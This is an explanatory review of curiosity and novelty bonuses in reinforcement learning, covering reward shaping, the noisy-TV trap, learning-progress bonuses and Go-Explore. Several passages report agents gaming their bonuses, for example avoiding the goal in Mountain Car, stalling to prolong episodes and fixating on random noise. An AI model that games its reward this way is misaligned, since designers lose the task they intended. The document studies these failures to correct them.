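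| Method | Runs | Result for the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RND | 20 | Baseline |
| PBIM, with and without normalisation | 1 each | No reward |
| GRM, normalised | 10 | Below RND (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, not normalised | 10 | Below RND (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Good at first, then fell below RND (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Above PIES (p = 0.00004) |
| ADOPES | 20 | Above RND (p = 0.038) and PIES (p = 0.000002) |
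| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Above PIES (p = 0.00006); fastest to learn |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. One run of each PBIM version would normally be weak evidence, but the size of the deductions explains the failure and makes it likely to recur.

The PIES agent's score dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues see a trade-off in which PIES can preserve the task's optimal policies or let the agent use the bonus effectively, but can't easily do both. They tested only one fading schedule, so a slower fade might have worked better. The failure still shows that restoring the right objective doesn't ensure that the agent will keep learning it.

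The advantage of ADOPES over RND is less secure. Forbes and colleagues tested three versions of their method, and a simple correction for three comparisons lowers the usual significance threshold to about 0.017, which a p-value of 0.038 would miss. Some of the improvement might also have come simply from choosing a lower bonus weight. PIES did well while its bonus was shrinking, and ADOPES learned faster with half the bonus, so the researchers concluded that the standard RND weight was probably too high. However, they did not include plain RND with half the bonus in the comparison.

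All of these results come from one game, in which more exploration usually helps. The experiment doesn't show whether ADOPS would restore the points that agents lose in easier Atari games when they are given curiosity bonuses. It also doesn't show that the trained agents were optimal, since none of the methods came close to solving the game.

### Treating learning as part of the task

Information can have lasting value, but the corrections so far treat exploration as something the agent should eventually stop receiving credit for. Lidayan and colleagues instead start from a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a larger problem whose states include the agent's whole history. A complete learning algorithm acts as a policy in this process because it chooses actions based on that history.

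One of their examples is a caterpillar that can eat at a weed for a reward of 21 per step. It can also pay 5 to move to a nearby bush, which has a 10% chance of offering food worth 150 per step. With γ = 0.95, the simple plans are worth:

- Stay at the weed forever: 21/0.05 = 420.
- Move to the bush and stay there, whatever it finds: 280.

A learner that compares only these plans stays at the weed. But the caterpillar could check the bush and return if there is no food. That plan is worth about 600, because an unsuccessful trip loses little reward and a successful one increases reward from then on. Many standard algorithms undervalue such trips because they choose the best policy for their current knowledge and ignore how new information will change their later choices.

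A novelty bonus can correct this underestimate of the value of information, whereas conventional shaping usually corrects the value of opportunity. A bonus misleads the agent when it rewards useless information. For example, the agent may learn every detail of an irrelevant room without earning any more reward from the task.

Lidayan and colleagues then apply potential-based shaping to the learning history h:

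F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

The potential φ can measure anything in the history, such as how many different states the agent has visited. The terms cancel over the agent's whole lifetime, as they do in Ng and colleagues' theorem, so this reward does not change which learning algorithm is best.

That result is useful in meta-reinforcement learning, where an outer learner trains another learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues tested it on pairs of slot machines with payout probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, assigned at random. The inner agent had 10 plays to find the better machine and use it. Without shaping, the outer learner at first produced agents that switched too much. It found a good strategy sooner when the researchers used, as a potential, the number of times the agent had played the first machine that paid out. When they added that number directly to the reward as a bonus, the outer learner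 produced agents that stayed with that machine even when it was the worse one.

### When the potential must be bounded and increasing

An ordinary agent chooses a policy for the next episode rather than a learning algorithm for its lifetime. As with ordinary potentials, the term γᴺφ(h) remains at the end of an N-step episode, so a policy could look better because it raises the potential.

Lidayan and colleagues avoid this by requiring a potential that never decreases and has an upper limit, so its remaining increase eventually falls below any chosen amount ε. From then on, shaping can favour the agent's policy by no more than ε. If the agent finds the policy with the highest shaped return, that policy is within ε of the best task return. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

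The proof also assumes that all episodes are the same length, because otherwise an agent could affect the remaining term by finishing early. When an episode ends early, the designer has to add all the shaping rewards that the agent would have received if its history had stayed unchanged until the time limit.

In one experiment, only one of 100 levers gave a reward, which was 10 at each pull. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. With γ = 0.9 and k levers already tried, repeating a lever gives a shaping reward of −0.1k, and trying a new one gives 0.9 − 0.1k. A new lever therefore always gives 0.9 more immediate shaping reward than a familiar one. This encourages the agent to search but is much less than the reward of 10 from the correct lever.

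Over 32 runs, DQN with this shaping tried more levers on average than DQN without it and still learned to pull the correct lever every time. Another agent, given a bonus for varying its last 10 pulls, kept switching between the correct lever and others because variety still earned rewards after the search was over.

Mountain Car is a harder test. An underpowered car starts in a valley and must first drive up one slope to gain enough speed to reach a goal on the other. The agent loses 1 point per step, for at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues gave PPO three kinds of added reward based on the car's horizontal distance from the bottom, with ten runs for each:

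- **Current distance as a bonus:** The car got further from the bottom early in training, but the agent eventually learned to avoid the goal and collect more of the bonus.
- **Current distance as an ordinary potential:** The agent did not learn to avoid the goal, but shaping didn't help it learn. This may be because it lost reward whenever the car rolled back to gain speed.
- **Greatest distance so far as a potential:** The agent reached the goal sooner and continued to do so.

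The record for greatest distance can't fall when the car rolls back, and the width of the track limits it. The researchers smoothed this record because the car sometimes reached a new distance by luck before the agent had learned to repeat it. The design relied on knowing that distance in either direction was useful, so it used more knowledge of the task than a general novelty bonus does.

### The objection to PBIM

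PBIM cancels the bonus at the end of each episode, which Lidayan and colleagues consider inappropriate for a reward that measures the value of information. Suppose the agent finds the key in the grid but runs out of time before it reaches the door. If the layout stays the same, it can go straight to the key in the next episode, but PBIM still cancels the entire bonus for finding it. A potential based on the learning history carries over between episodes, so the agent keeps credit for the discovery.

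The objection concerns whether the reward describes what is useful for learning. It does not affect PBIM's proof, which is about the best policy within an episode. PBIM also preserves the optimal policies from the first episode, whereas a bounded, increasing potential is guaranteed to do so only once it has almost stopped growing, and may favour the wrong policy until then.

### A repair for prediction-error curiosity

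A prediction-error bonus does not meet the bounded and increasing condition because the error can rise and fall with every observation. Lidayan and colleagues propose replacing it with the sum of two shaping rewards:

1. **Unfamiliar states:** A fixed model predicts features of the current state, and its error serves as an ordinary state potential. The agent gains reward when it enters an unfamiliar area and loses it when it leaves.
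2. **Better predictions:** The designer tests the agent's forward model on a fixed set of past transitions and uses the best accuracy so far as a potential over the learning history. The agent gains reward when its model improves, and bad predictions alone earn nothing.

The designer can occasionally update the fixed model and choose new test transitions so that the agent keeps exploring. The fixed model must not change during an episode, and the test transitions must stay the same long enough for the accuracy to level off.

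Lidayan and colleagues tested this on a chain of eight states with a reward at the far end. Near the start, an action called "watch TV" moved the agent at random between two states, so the forward model could not reliably predict the result. With a large enough prediction-error bonus, the agent kept watching and earned almost no task reward. With the repaired bonus, it found the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus and learned to collect it. Each part helped when used alone. The results were averages over 20 runs.

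The small chain made the repair unusually easy. The researchers set the fixed model's errors by hand, at 0 for the starting state, 1 for the next three and 3 for the rest, so the potential was higher in the half of the chain that contained the reward. In a larger environment, the fixed model's uncertainty might be highest in places unrelated to the task, and someone would have to choose test transitions that represent what the agent needs to learn.

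## Why do curious agents get stuck on noise?

Curious agents get stuck on noise because their bonus measures how badly they predict, and random events stay unpredictable however long the agent watches them. The standard example is a television showing static. The agent can learn nothing from it but earns a bonus for every new picture. Researchers have proposed several remedies, but most work against only some kinds of noise.

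### Errors worth rewarding

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more experience reduces it. For example, an agent can find out whether its key fits a door by trying it once. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, so it remains however much data the agent collects. Seeing many flips of a fair coin doesn't help the agent predict the next one.

Suppose the bonus is the agent's surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability its model gave to what happened. If a door always opens, a perfect model gives that outcome a probability of 1, and the bonus is 0. If pressing a button switches a television to one of eight channels at random, a perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/8, and the agent earns 3 bits with every press. With sixteen channels, it would earn 4 bits. Burda and colleagues point out that the expected bonus under a perfect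 model equals the outcome's entropy (its average unpredictability), so a fully trained agent seeks out whatever is most random.

In the paper that introduced RND, Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction may be wrong:

1. **Too little data:** The model has seen few similar examples.
2. **Randomness:** The outcome is random.
3. **A poor model:** The model lacks necessary information or is too simple for the task.
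4. **Poor training:** A good enough model exists, but training has not found it.

They consider only the first source of error useful as a bonus, because the agent can correct it by collecting more examples. But the agent observes only the total error and cannot tell how much comes from each source.

Missing information is a less clear case. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Ermolov and Sebe, 2020) considers a labyrinth of rooms that look alike. An agent may fail to predict the next room because it has not been there yet in the current episode. The paper argues that this uncertainty should also attract the agent, since a visit would resolve it. The agent should therefore get a bonus for missing information that it can find, but not for information that is permanently out of reach.

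### The television in the maze

The television was originally a thought experiment. Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their experiments on games, so in 2018 they built a test for it. They added a television to their nine-room maze, where agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach the goal, and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random.

The television drastically slowed learning for two agents with prediction-error bonuses, one using inverse-model features and the other using features from a fixed random network. With long enough training, the agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in some runs.

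If the bonus for watching the television is too small to outweigh the reward for reaching the goal, the television can delay the agent without changing the optimal policy. This might explain the partial recovery, but the researchers did not test it.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found a similar trap in an ordinary Atari game, Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which appear in new random positions each time the player leaves one maze and enters the next. An agent trained only on ICM's bonus kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

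The trap also raised the agent's score, since new banks sometimes appeared on top of the car. As the score rose, the agent covered less and less of each maze. When the researchers changed the bonus to discount randomness, the agent explored more of the maze but scored poorly. A high score therefore does not always mean that a curious agent has explored.

### Features that leave out the noise

ICM's inverse model was an early remedy. Its features leave out noise that the agent cannot affect, but this stops working when the agent controls the noise. If pressing a button changes the channel, the change on the screen helps identify the action, so the features may include the television. The 2018 maze had such a television, and the inverse-model features did not protect the agent from it.

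Burda and colleagues note that the features may also omit important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect. In Montezuma's Revenge, the inverse model may not learn much. Ermolov and Sebe trained one on 400,000 observations from a random player, and it identified the action only about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing.

### A target without randomness

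RND's fixed target removes the second and third sources of error. A television with eight channels soon yields little bonus, because the predictor learns the target's output for all eight pictures.

RND still fails when a television never repeats a picture. The predictor has not trained on any new picture it receives, so its error stays high for lack of data, which is the source of error that RND is meant to reward. The bonus is correct that each picture is new, but new pictures of static are useless to the agent.

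Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders by adding an action that replaced the next game frame with photographs from a large collection. Both RND and the inverse-model agent did well without this action but got trapped when it was available.

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) used an even harder version of the noisy television. The agent had to find a red box in a 3D maze, and at any point it could choose to watch a newly generated image of white noise. Over five training runs of 4 million steps each, RND did worse than an agent with no bonus, and so did an agent rewarded for disagreement between several models.

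Their remedy adds a memory network to RND. This network is trained to reconstruct the pattern of RND's errors, and the bonus is its reconstruction error. If the same kind of RND error keeps occurring, the network learns to reconstruct it and the bonus falls. The researchers suggest that the network can also learn to copy patternless noise from input to output.

With the memory, the agent's average return was 0.9, compared with 0.85 with no bonus. It watched less television than the plain RND agent, but noisy images still earned the largest bonuses among the moments the researchers examined. The test is good evidence of RND's weakness but weaker evidence that a bonus helps, since an agent could usually find the box without one.

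### Subtracting the noise

Another remedy is to estimate how random each outcome is and subtract that from the prediction error. The aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), from Mavor-Parker and colleagues, has a network with two outputs for each pixel: a prediction of its next value and an estimate σ̂² of how much that value varies at random. The bonus is

bonus = average over pixels of [(actual value − prediction)² − η × σ̂²]

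where η controls how much of the estimated noise the agent subtracts. For a coin coded as 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. Training pushes σ̂² towards the average squared error that remains, also 0.25. At η = 1, the bonus for watching the coin falls to zero.

In small grid worlds, a television that the agent could switch on had almost no effect on how many states AMA visited, while an agent rewarded for plain prediction error explored far less. AMA also did best in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when the distracting action was available. Without that action, RND and the inverse-model agent did better than AMA.

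The weak point is the noise estimate. An exploring agent needs it most in unfamiliar places, where the network may make large errors because it has little data. The estimate could wrongly count those errors as randomness. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may remove more than the random part, and that the estimates become less reliable as the agent moves further from familiar territory.

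### Rewarding learning progress

A learning-progress bonus rewards the agent for improvements in its model. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, the same year as his bonus for prediction error. A coin toss should earn nothing because the model's predictions stop improving. When Burda and colleagues introduced RND in 2018, they considered such bonuses too computationally demanding to use at scale. Recent versions need less computation because they train a second, smaller model to predict errors.

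Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their version Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). The agent trains a model to predict the next observation and updates it at regular intervals. A separate error model estimates how large the prediction error would have been before the latest update. The bonus is

bonus = expected log error before the update − actual log error now

where the error is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the observation. If the error model expects 0.04 and the actual error is 0.01, the bonus is ln(0.04) − ln(0.01), or about 1.39. For the coin, both errors are 0.25 and the bonus is zero. Because of the logarithms, halving an error earns about 0.69 whether the error was large or small.

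The designer could keep the old model and compare both models on the same observation. Hou and colleagues prove that a comparison with one particular earlier model can be negative even when the agent has gained information, so they use the expected error. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the bonus is at least proportional to the information gain and that each is zero only when the other is. An observation that provides less information could still earn a larger bonus, so this lower limit does not guarantee that the bonus rises with information gain, although they describe it that way.

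Their tests compare LPM with several other bonuses, with and without noise. In one, a version of Mountain Car, the researchers divide the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells. The noisy version adds a control that freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. The table shows the percentage of cells each agent visited, averaged over five runs:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
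|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33% |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 39% |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 86% |

LPM lost the least coverage when noise was added, but the disagreement bonus did better without noise. LPM's advantage over the disagreement bonus with noise is uncertain because LPM's results varied by about 15 percentage points between runs. AMA did badly even without noise, so its low score with noise can't be attributed only to a failure to handle noise.

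In a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states, LPM visited the most states when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, a bonus based on how far apart observations were in time led to slightly more states visited than LPM. LPM also had the best score in four of six tests on Atari games with and without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, and RND within 50 million.

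*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) starts from a broader measure of progress. After each update, its ideal bonus would add up the improvement on every transition the agent has seen. Computing this directly would take more computation with every step, but most of the sum cancels. If the error on a transition is 10 at the visit and falls to 8, then 5, then 3 by the end of training, the improvements add up to 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, which equals 10 − 3. Without discounting, each visit therefore contributes the transition's current error minus its error at the end of training.

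The agent does not know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it:

bonus = current prediction error − critic's estimate of the remaining error

After each observation, the prediction model trains on it, and the critic learns to predict the model's remaining error. The critic's task is easier than the model's because the critic has to learn only how predictable each place is, not what the agent will see there.

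Bhaskara and Wang tested this in a 30 × 30 grid where every square shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each square always shows the same picture. In the other half, the picture is random at every visit, so even a perfect model has an error of about 7.07. The agent starts on the border. The table shows the model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs:

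| Bonus | Final error |
|---|---|
| Current error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, given the picture | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

The one-step improvement bonus is also a learning-progress bonus, but it ended worse than random exploration. It compares the error on a picture before and after the model trains on that same picture. Training brings the prediction closer to that picture even if the picture is random, so the agent can earn a reward without improving its next prediction. Bhaskara and Wang also argue that one observation gives too noisy an estimate of the error that will remain. LPM avoids rewarding this memorisation because it tests the updated model on a new observation.

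Random movement was hard to beat here because the grid had no obstacles and the agent could easily wander into the learnable half. RND's performance depended heavily on which input the designer chose. With the agent's position as input, it did slightly better than random movement, but with the picture it almost completely failed. Visit counts did much worse than position-based RND, even though both reward seldom-visited squares, so how the learner responded to each bonus may also have affected the results.

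The critic's estimate for the random half came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for an agent that moved randomly and 95% for one given the true noise level. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps returning and collects the data needed to correct the estimate. An overestimate could be harder to correct, because it makes the agent less likely to go back.

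Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only in this grid, and they measured the prediction model's accuracy, not success at a task. Neither their bonus nor LPM's is guaranteed to preserve the task's optimal policies. The potential-based repair by Lidayan and colleagues also rewards better predictions, but was designed to provide that guarantee.

### The alarm machine

In all these experiments, an agent might fail because its bonus rewards the wrong behaviour or because it has not learned to maximise the bonus. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) remove the second possibility by calculating exactly which policies earn the highest return from each bonus, without training any agents.

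Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes:

- **Inspect:** The machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display stays off.
- **Play:** The machine does not reveal the answer, but its display keeps running. The agent's buttons select a digit, and a coin toss selects the colour.

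In both modes, the agent checks at every second step whether the alarm is ringing. It already knows the rule behind the display, so playing with it teaches the agent nothing. An agent that wants to learn about the machine should inspect it, but three common bonuses favour playing:

- **Count bonus:** There are four possible observations. After inspecting, the agent sees the same blank observation almost every time, and the bonus for it shrinks. The display produces more variety. Over 100 steps, a bonus of 1/√N for the Nth sighting adds up to at most about 20 with inspection and about 30 with play. For any period of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips inspection.
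- **Surprise:** The first observation is worth 2 bits of surprise in either mode. After that, the random colour is worth 1 bit each time the display changes, while a blank display is worth nothing. Playing is optimal for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- **Empowerment:** This rewards the agent for its influence over later observations. In play mode, the buttons control the digit, which is worth 1 bit whenever the display is active. In inspect mode, they control nothing.

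Viteri and colleagues compare how well policies explore without relying on any of these bonuses. In their definition, one policy explores at least as well as a second if someone with only the first policy's record could generate records with the same probabilities as the second policy's. They must be able to match those probabilities to any desired accuracy in every possible version of the environment, without knowing which version is the real one. The first policy may take as long as it needs to collect its record.

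Inspecting passes this test. Someone with the inspecting agent's record can copy the alarm observations and toss coins to imitate the display, but someone with the playing agent's record can't reproduce the inspection result. After 1,000 silent checks, the playing agent has the same evidence whether the alarm will ring at the next check or never. Anyone guessing the inspection result from that evidence will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

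The criterion is strict because it is based on the worst case. In the prior that Viteri and colleagues use, the alarm has a 50% chance of never ringing, and longer delays are increasingly unlikely. After ten silent checks, the chance that it will still ring is about 0.1%. If the criterion used the average error under this prior, an agent that plays would, with unlimited time, do as well as one that inspects. The case against the three bonuses in this example therefore depends on requiring accuracy in every possible world, however improbable, although inspecting also gives the answer much sooner.

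Viteri and colleagues apply the criterion to other objectives as well, using separate small examples for some of them:

| Objective | Do its optimal policies pass? |
|---|---|
| Count bonus, surprise, empowerment | No on the alarm machine, under the conditions above |
| Information gain | Yes on the alarm machine with discounting; without it, all policies tie |
| Brier gain (squared change in beliefs) | Same as information gain |
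| Absolute change in beliefs | Yes on the alarm machine; no in a four-bit example |
| Spreading visits evenly over states | No in a three-state example |
| Accuracy in reproducing other policies' records | Yes, always |

The way an objective measures learning can change how much an agent learns, as the four-bit example shows. The agent starts with 16 equally likely possibilities. It can learn all four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If the reward is information gain, the agent gets 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, so it learns everything. If the reward is absolute change, which adds up how much each probability moves, the agent gets 1.875 for the single large update and 1 for each of the three smaller ones, so it earns more by never learning the fourth bit.

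Without discounting, information gain fails to separate the policies on the alarm machine because the uncertainty of an agent that plays also shrinks towards zero on average. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, this failure cannot occur, because total information gain and total Brier gain increase with every strict improvement in exploration.

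The researchers' own score measures how accurately a policy's record can reproduce others. It rewards every strict improvement, even with infinitely many worlds, but they also prove that no general algorithm can compute such a score for every policy. In 22 small problems, they optimised a simplified version over three steps and tested it on four-step records. It beat the Brier objective in 18 and lost in two. However, an earlier version had not won at all, and the researchers had looked at the 22 cases before designing the final comparison.

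An agent in training could also do better than the theory suggests. If it can restart the machine, it may inspect in one run and play in another, so its combined experience would include the answer even if its final policy is to play. The calculations cover only the behaviour each bonus favours once learning has succeeded, so they don't measure how much a real agent would discover during training.

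## What else goes wrong with novelty bonuses?

Besides drawing agents to noise, a novelty bonus can run out before the agent finishes exploring an area, lead the agent into danger, or reward discoveries unrelated to the task. It can also give the agent a reason to prolong an episode. The weight β affects several of these problems, and its best value changes during training.

### Losing track of the frontier

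Suppose a maze has two long corridors, and the task reward is at the end of the right one. The agent explores the right corridor as far as the middle and earns most of the bonus available in that half. A few random moves then take it into the left corridor, where every square is new, and it trains there for a long time. As its neural network adapts to the left corridor, the agent forgets how to get through the right one. It would still earn a full bonus in the far half of the right corridor, but it now earns almost nothing on the squares leading there, so it has to find the way again without guidance.

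Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, use the term detachment for this problem, in which the agent stops visiting a promising area before exploring it thoroughly. They argue that if the bonus grows back after a while, the agent could repeat the same cycle endlessly. MBIE-EB should be less vulnerable than an agent that learns only a policy, because it plans with a model of the task that still contains the route to the unexplored squares.

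Detachment is a hypothesis about why earlier agents failed, and the maze only illustrates it. Ecoffet and colleagues have more direct evidence for a second problem, derailment, in which the agent's exploratory actions keep it from returning to a distant place.

Suppose the route to an unexplored room takes 100 correct actions, and any random action ruins the attempt. If the agent acts at random 10% of the time, it completes the route about once in 38,000 tries. At 1%, it completes the route 37% of the time. But it then takes only about one random action every hundred steps, so it barely explores the new room. Starting with a lot of randomness and reducing it later doesn't solve this, because the agent reaches the room only after it has almost stopped exploring.

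Ideally, the agent would act predictably in familiar places and more randomly in new ones. Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that neural networks learn to do this on their own, because the networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Designers commonly add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, but it encourages randomness along the whole familiar route as well as in the new places at the end.

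The evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for succeeding. An agent with a count bonus trained for a billion frames and never found the reward. In all 20 runs, it discovered how to grasp the object with both sides of its gripper, but in 18 of them it grasped the object no more than a tenth as often as it merely touched it, even though grasping often earned one of the highest bonuses available.

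The agent rarely repeated something it had already done, despite a strong incentive to do so, as the derailment hypothesis predicts. But grasping is hard for robots to learn anyway, so we cannot use these counts to separate the effect of random actions from that of slow learning.

### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, the method that Ecoffet and colleagues propose, keeps an archive of places the agent has reached. It groups similar states into cells, which in the basic Atari version are shrunken greyscale copies of the screen. It then repeats four steps:

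1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there with random actions, for 100 steps in Atari games. The agent usually repeats its previous action, which helps it keep going in one direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent reached a known cell by a shorter or higher-scoring route, store that route instead.

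The archive prevents detachment, and returning to an archived state before exploring prevents derailment. The simplest way to return is to restore a saved copy of the simulator, but the resulting action sequences may work only under the exact conditions in which the agent found them. A second phase therefore trains a policy to cope with randomness. It uses a modified version of the method that Salimans and Chen applied to a recorded playthrough, with Go-Explore's routes as the recordings.

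Novelty determines what goes into the archive but is not part of the reward in this second phase, so the final policy trains on the game's points and the designer does not have to choose a β.

The table compares average scores in two games. The hand-chosen features are the agent's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also the level and the keys it holds.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
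|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result under the same test conditions | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore with shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen features | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen features and a learned return | 97,728 | 20,093 |

In the last version, the agent learns a policy for travelling back to a chosen cell instead of restoring a saved state. Even after 10 to 12 billion frames, it scored far below the version that restores saved states, although its scores were still rising. But it scored far above the earlier results, so restoring saved states cannot be the only reason Go-Explore works. The policy also helped with exploration, because the agent eventually discovered over four times as many new cells when it used the policy to head for further cells as when it took random actions.

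On the robot task, Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves using a fiftieth of the frames given to the count-bonus agent. The second phase brought Go-Explore's total to about as many frames as the count-bonus agent had, and the trained policies then succeeded in 99% of trials. Both agents used the same description of the arm and the object, so the comparison supports returning to a known state before exploring over rewarding novelty.

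Restoring saved states can also mislead the search. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot that has to cross a busy highway with an overpass some distance away. By saving its state after each lucky step, Go-Explore could find a path straight through the traffic and keep it because it is shorter than the route over the overpass. No policy could repeat that crossing reliably with different cars. Using a learned policy to return to saved states avoids this problem because the robot has to cross in new traffic each time, but this approach needs much more experience.

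### Lingering near danger

RND agents sometimes start to repeatedly take risks once they have collected all the points they can reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues saw them jump back and forth over a moving skull, move between laser gates, and get on and off disappearing bridges. Agents playing Pitfall! behaved similarly.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent's past experience contains few of them. The paper matches spikes in the bonus to events on the screen during one episode of Montezuma's Revenge. Eight spikes coincided with narrow escapes from an enemy and four with losing a life.

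This explanation is tentative and probably incomplete, since an agent that keeps jumping over the same skull should eventually find it familiar. The agent may also have little reason to be careful, because it has already collected the points it knows how to get and its bonus return continues after a game over.

A designer could penalise each lost life, but a penalty can also discourage exploration. In Malegaonkar and colleagues' invisible-path task, agents with a penalty and no bonus learned to stay where they were safe. Lost lives would be a more serious problem outside a game, because a physical robot might break itself or something else while looking for rare situations. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest first collecting many kinds of failure in simulation so that an agent could learn to explore safely in the real world, but they leave this to future work.

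### New but irrelevant

Suppose the key-and-door grid also has ten lamps that the agent can switch on and off, with no effect on the door. The lamps have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a table of visit counts needs 1,024 times as many entries. The agent can earn a count bonus for each new combination without going near the key. This problem differs from noise because the lamps are perfectly predictable. A prediction-error bonus would probably fade sooner, once the agent had learned how the lamps work.

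This problem arises even in small experiments. In their DoorKey tests, Forbes and colleagues left the agent's direction and the door's state out of the visit counts to avoid a combinatorial explosion.

The Go-Explore scores suggest how much irrelevant novelty can lower an agent's score. Replacing shrunken screens with a few relevant features raised the score about 40-fold in Montezuma's Revenge and 15-fold in Pitfall!. Some of the gain in Montezuma's Revenge came from a better rule for choosing which cell to return to, which the features made possible. That rule made little difference in Pitfall!, so the comparison there shows the effect of the features themselves more clearly. However, a shrunken screen can also merge places that should be separate, so irrelevant detail may not explain the whole difference.

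Choosing the features by hand requires knowledge of the task, which a general novelty bonus is not supposed to need. Good features may also not be enough, since the count-bonus agent in the robot task had well-chosen features and still failed.

A more general approach is to reward novelty only in things the agent controls, as ICM's inverse model is meant to do. This would not filter out the lamps, because they respond to the agent's actions. It could also filter out things the agent needs to know about but cannot control, such as a gate on a timer.

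### Prolonging or ending an episode

Most novelty bonuses are never negative, so an agent can often collect more by making an episode last longer. In DoorKey, it could stall by turning left and right on the spot. Forbes and colleagues worked out when this pays. Suppose the agent is one step from a goal worth 1, has visited its current square n times, and earns a bonus of α/n at the nth visit. Waiting t steps is better than going straight to the goal if

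1 − γᵗ < α × [1/(n+1) + γ/(n+2) + … + γᵗ⁻¹/(n+t)]

The left side is what the agent loses by reaching the goal later, and the right side is the extra bonus. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent on its first visit gains most by waiting three or four steps. Even a ten-step wait is slightly better than none, because the extra bonus is 0.0498 and the loss is 0.0489.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues point out that an agent that loses reward at every step will try to end the episode as quickly as possible. Subtracting the average bonus from each step's reward can therefore make shorter episodes more attractive when the agent can influence their length. If every episode had the same length, adding or subtracting a constant at each step would make no difference.

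The end of an episode can also reveal what the designer wants, so Burda and colleagues hid it from their curious agents. The agents then treated death as an ordinary transition, to be avoided only if what followed was boring.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports the same leak in a different setting, where human feedback was supposed to be the agent's only guidance. In the robot simulations, an episode normally ended when, for example, the robot fell over. The researchers replaced this rule with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In Atari games, they hid lost lives and episode endings from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode.

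### Choosing the weight and changing it over time

Before the agent finds any task reward, the bonus is the only reward it receives, so in principle its options rank in the same order for any positive weight β on the bonus. In practice, a very small bonus may have no visible effect, especially if the learner also receives an entropy bonus. Once the agent finds task reward, β determines how much of that reward it will give up for novelty. A large β that helped at first can then lead the agent to pursue novelty instead of the task.

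In the DoorKey tests with γ = 0.995, the agent needed 2.88 million training steps to converge with a bonus weight α of 0.02, and more than twice as many with an α of 0.025, though some of that increase may be due to chance. The higher weight lengthened the final route by only 1.5 steps. Both weights made the agent take more steps than necessary, but without a bonus it almost never reached the goal.

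The discount factor for the bonus acts as a second weight, since raising it makes a lasting bonus worth more in total. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues found that raising this factor from 0.99 to 0.999 hurt the RND agent's score, while the same change to the task reward's discount factor greatly improved it.

The harm a bonus does also depends on how quickly it fades. In their cliff-walking test, Forbes and colleagues gave RND's predictor a very low learning rate because the bonus might otherwise have dropped to almost zero during training. They also multiplied the bonus by 1,000. The harm they found therefore came from a bonus they had deliberately made last, and RND with ordinary settings might have done less damage in such a small grid.

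Designers can fade the bonus out on a fixed schedule, as in PIES, or let an algorithm such as EIPO adjust its weight. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead searched for a schedule by simulated evolution. The task reward stayed at full strength throughout, and the schedule controlled three added rewards:

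- **Agency:** 1 whenever an action changes the agent's position, direction or what it carries.
- **Novelty:** a count bonus of 1/√N.
- **Reactivity:** a reward for being close to the goal.

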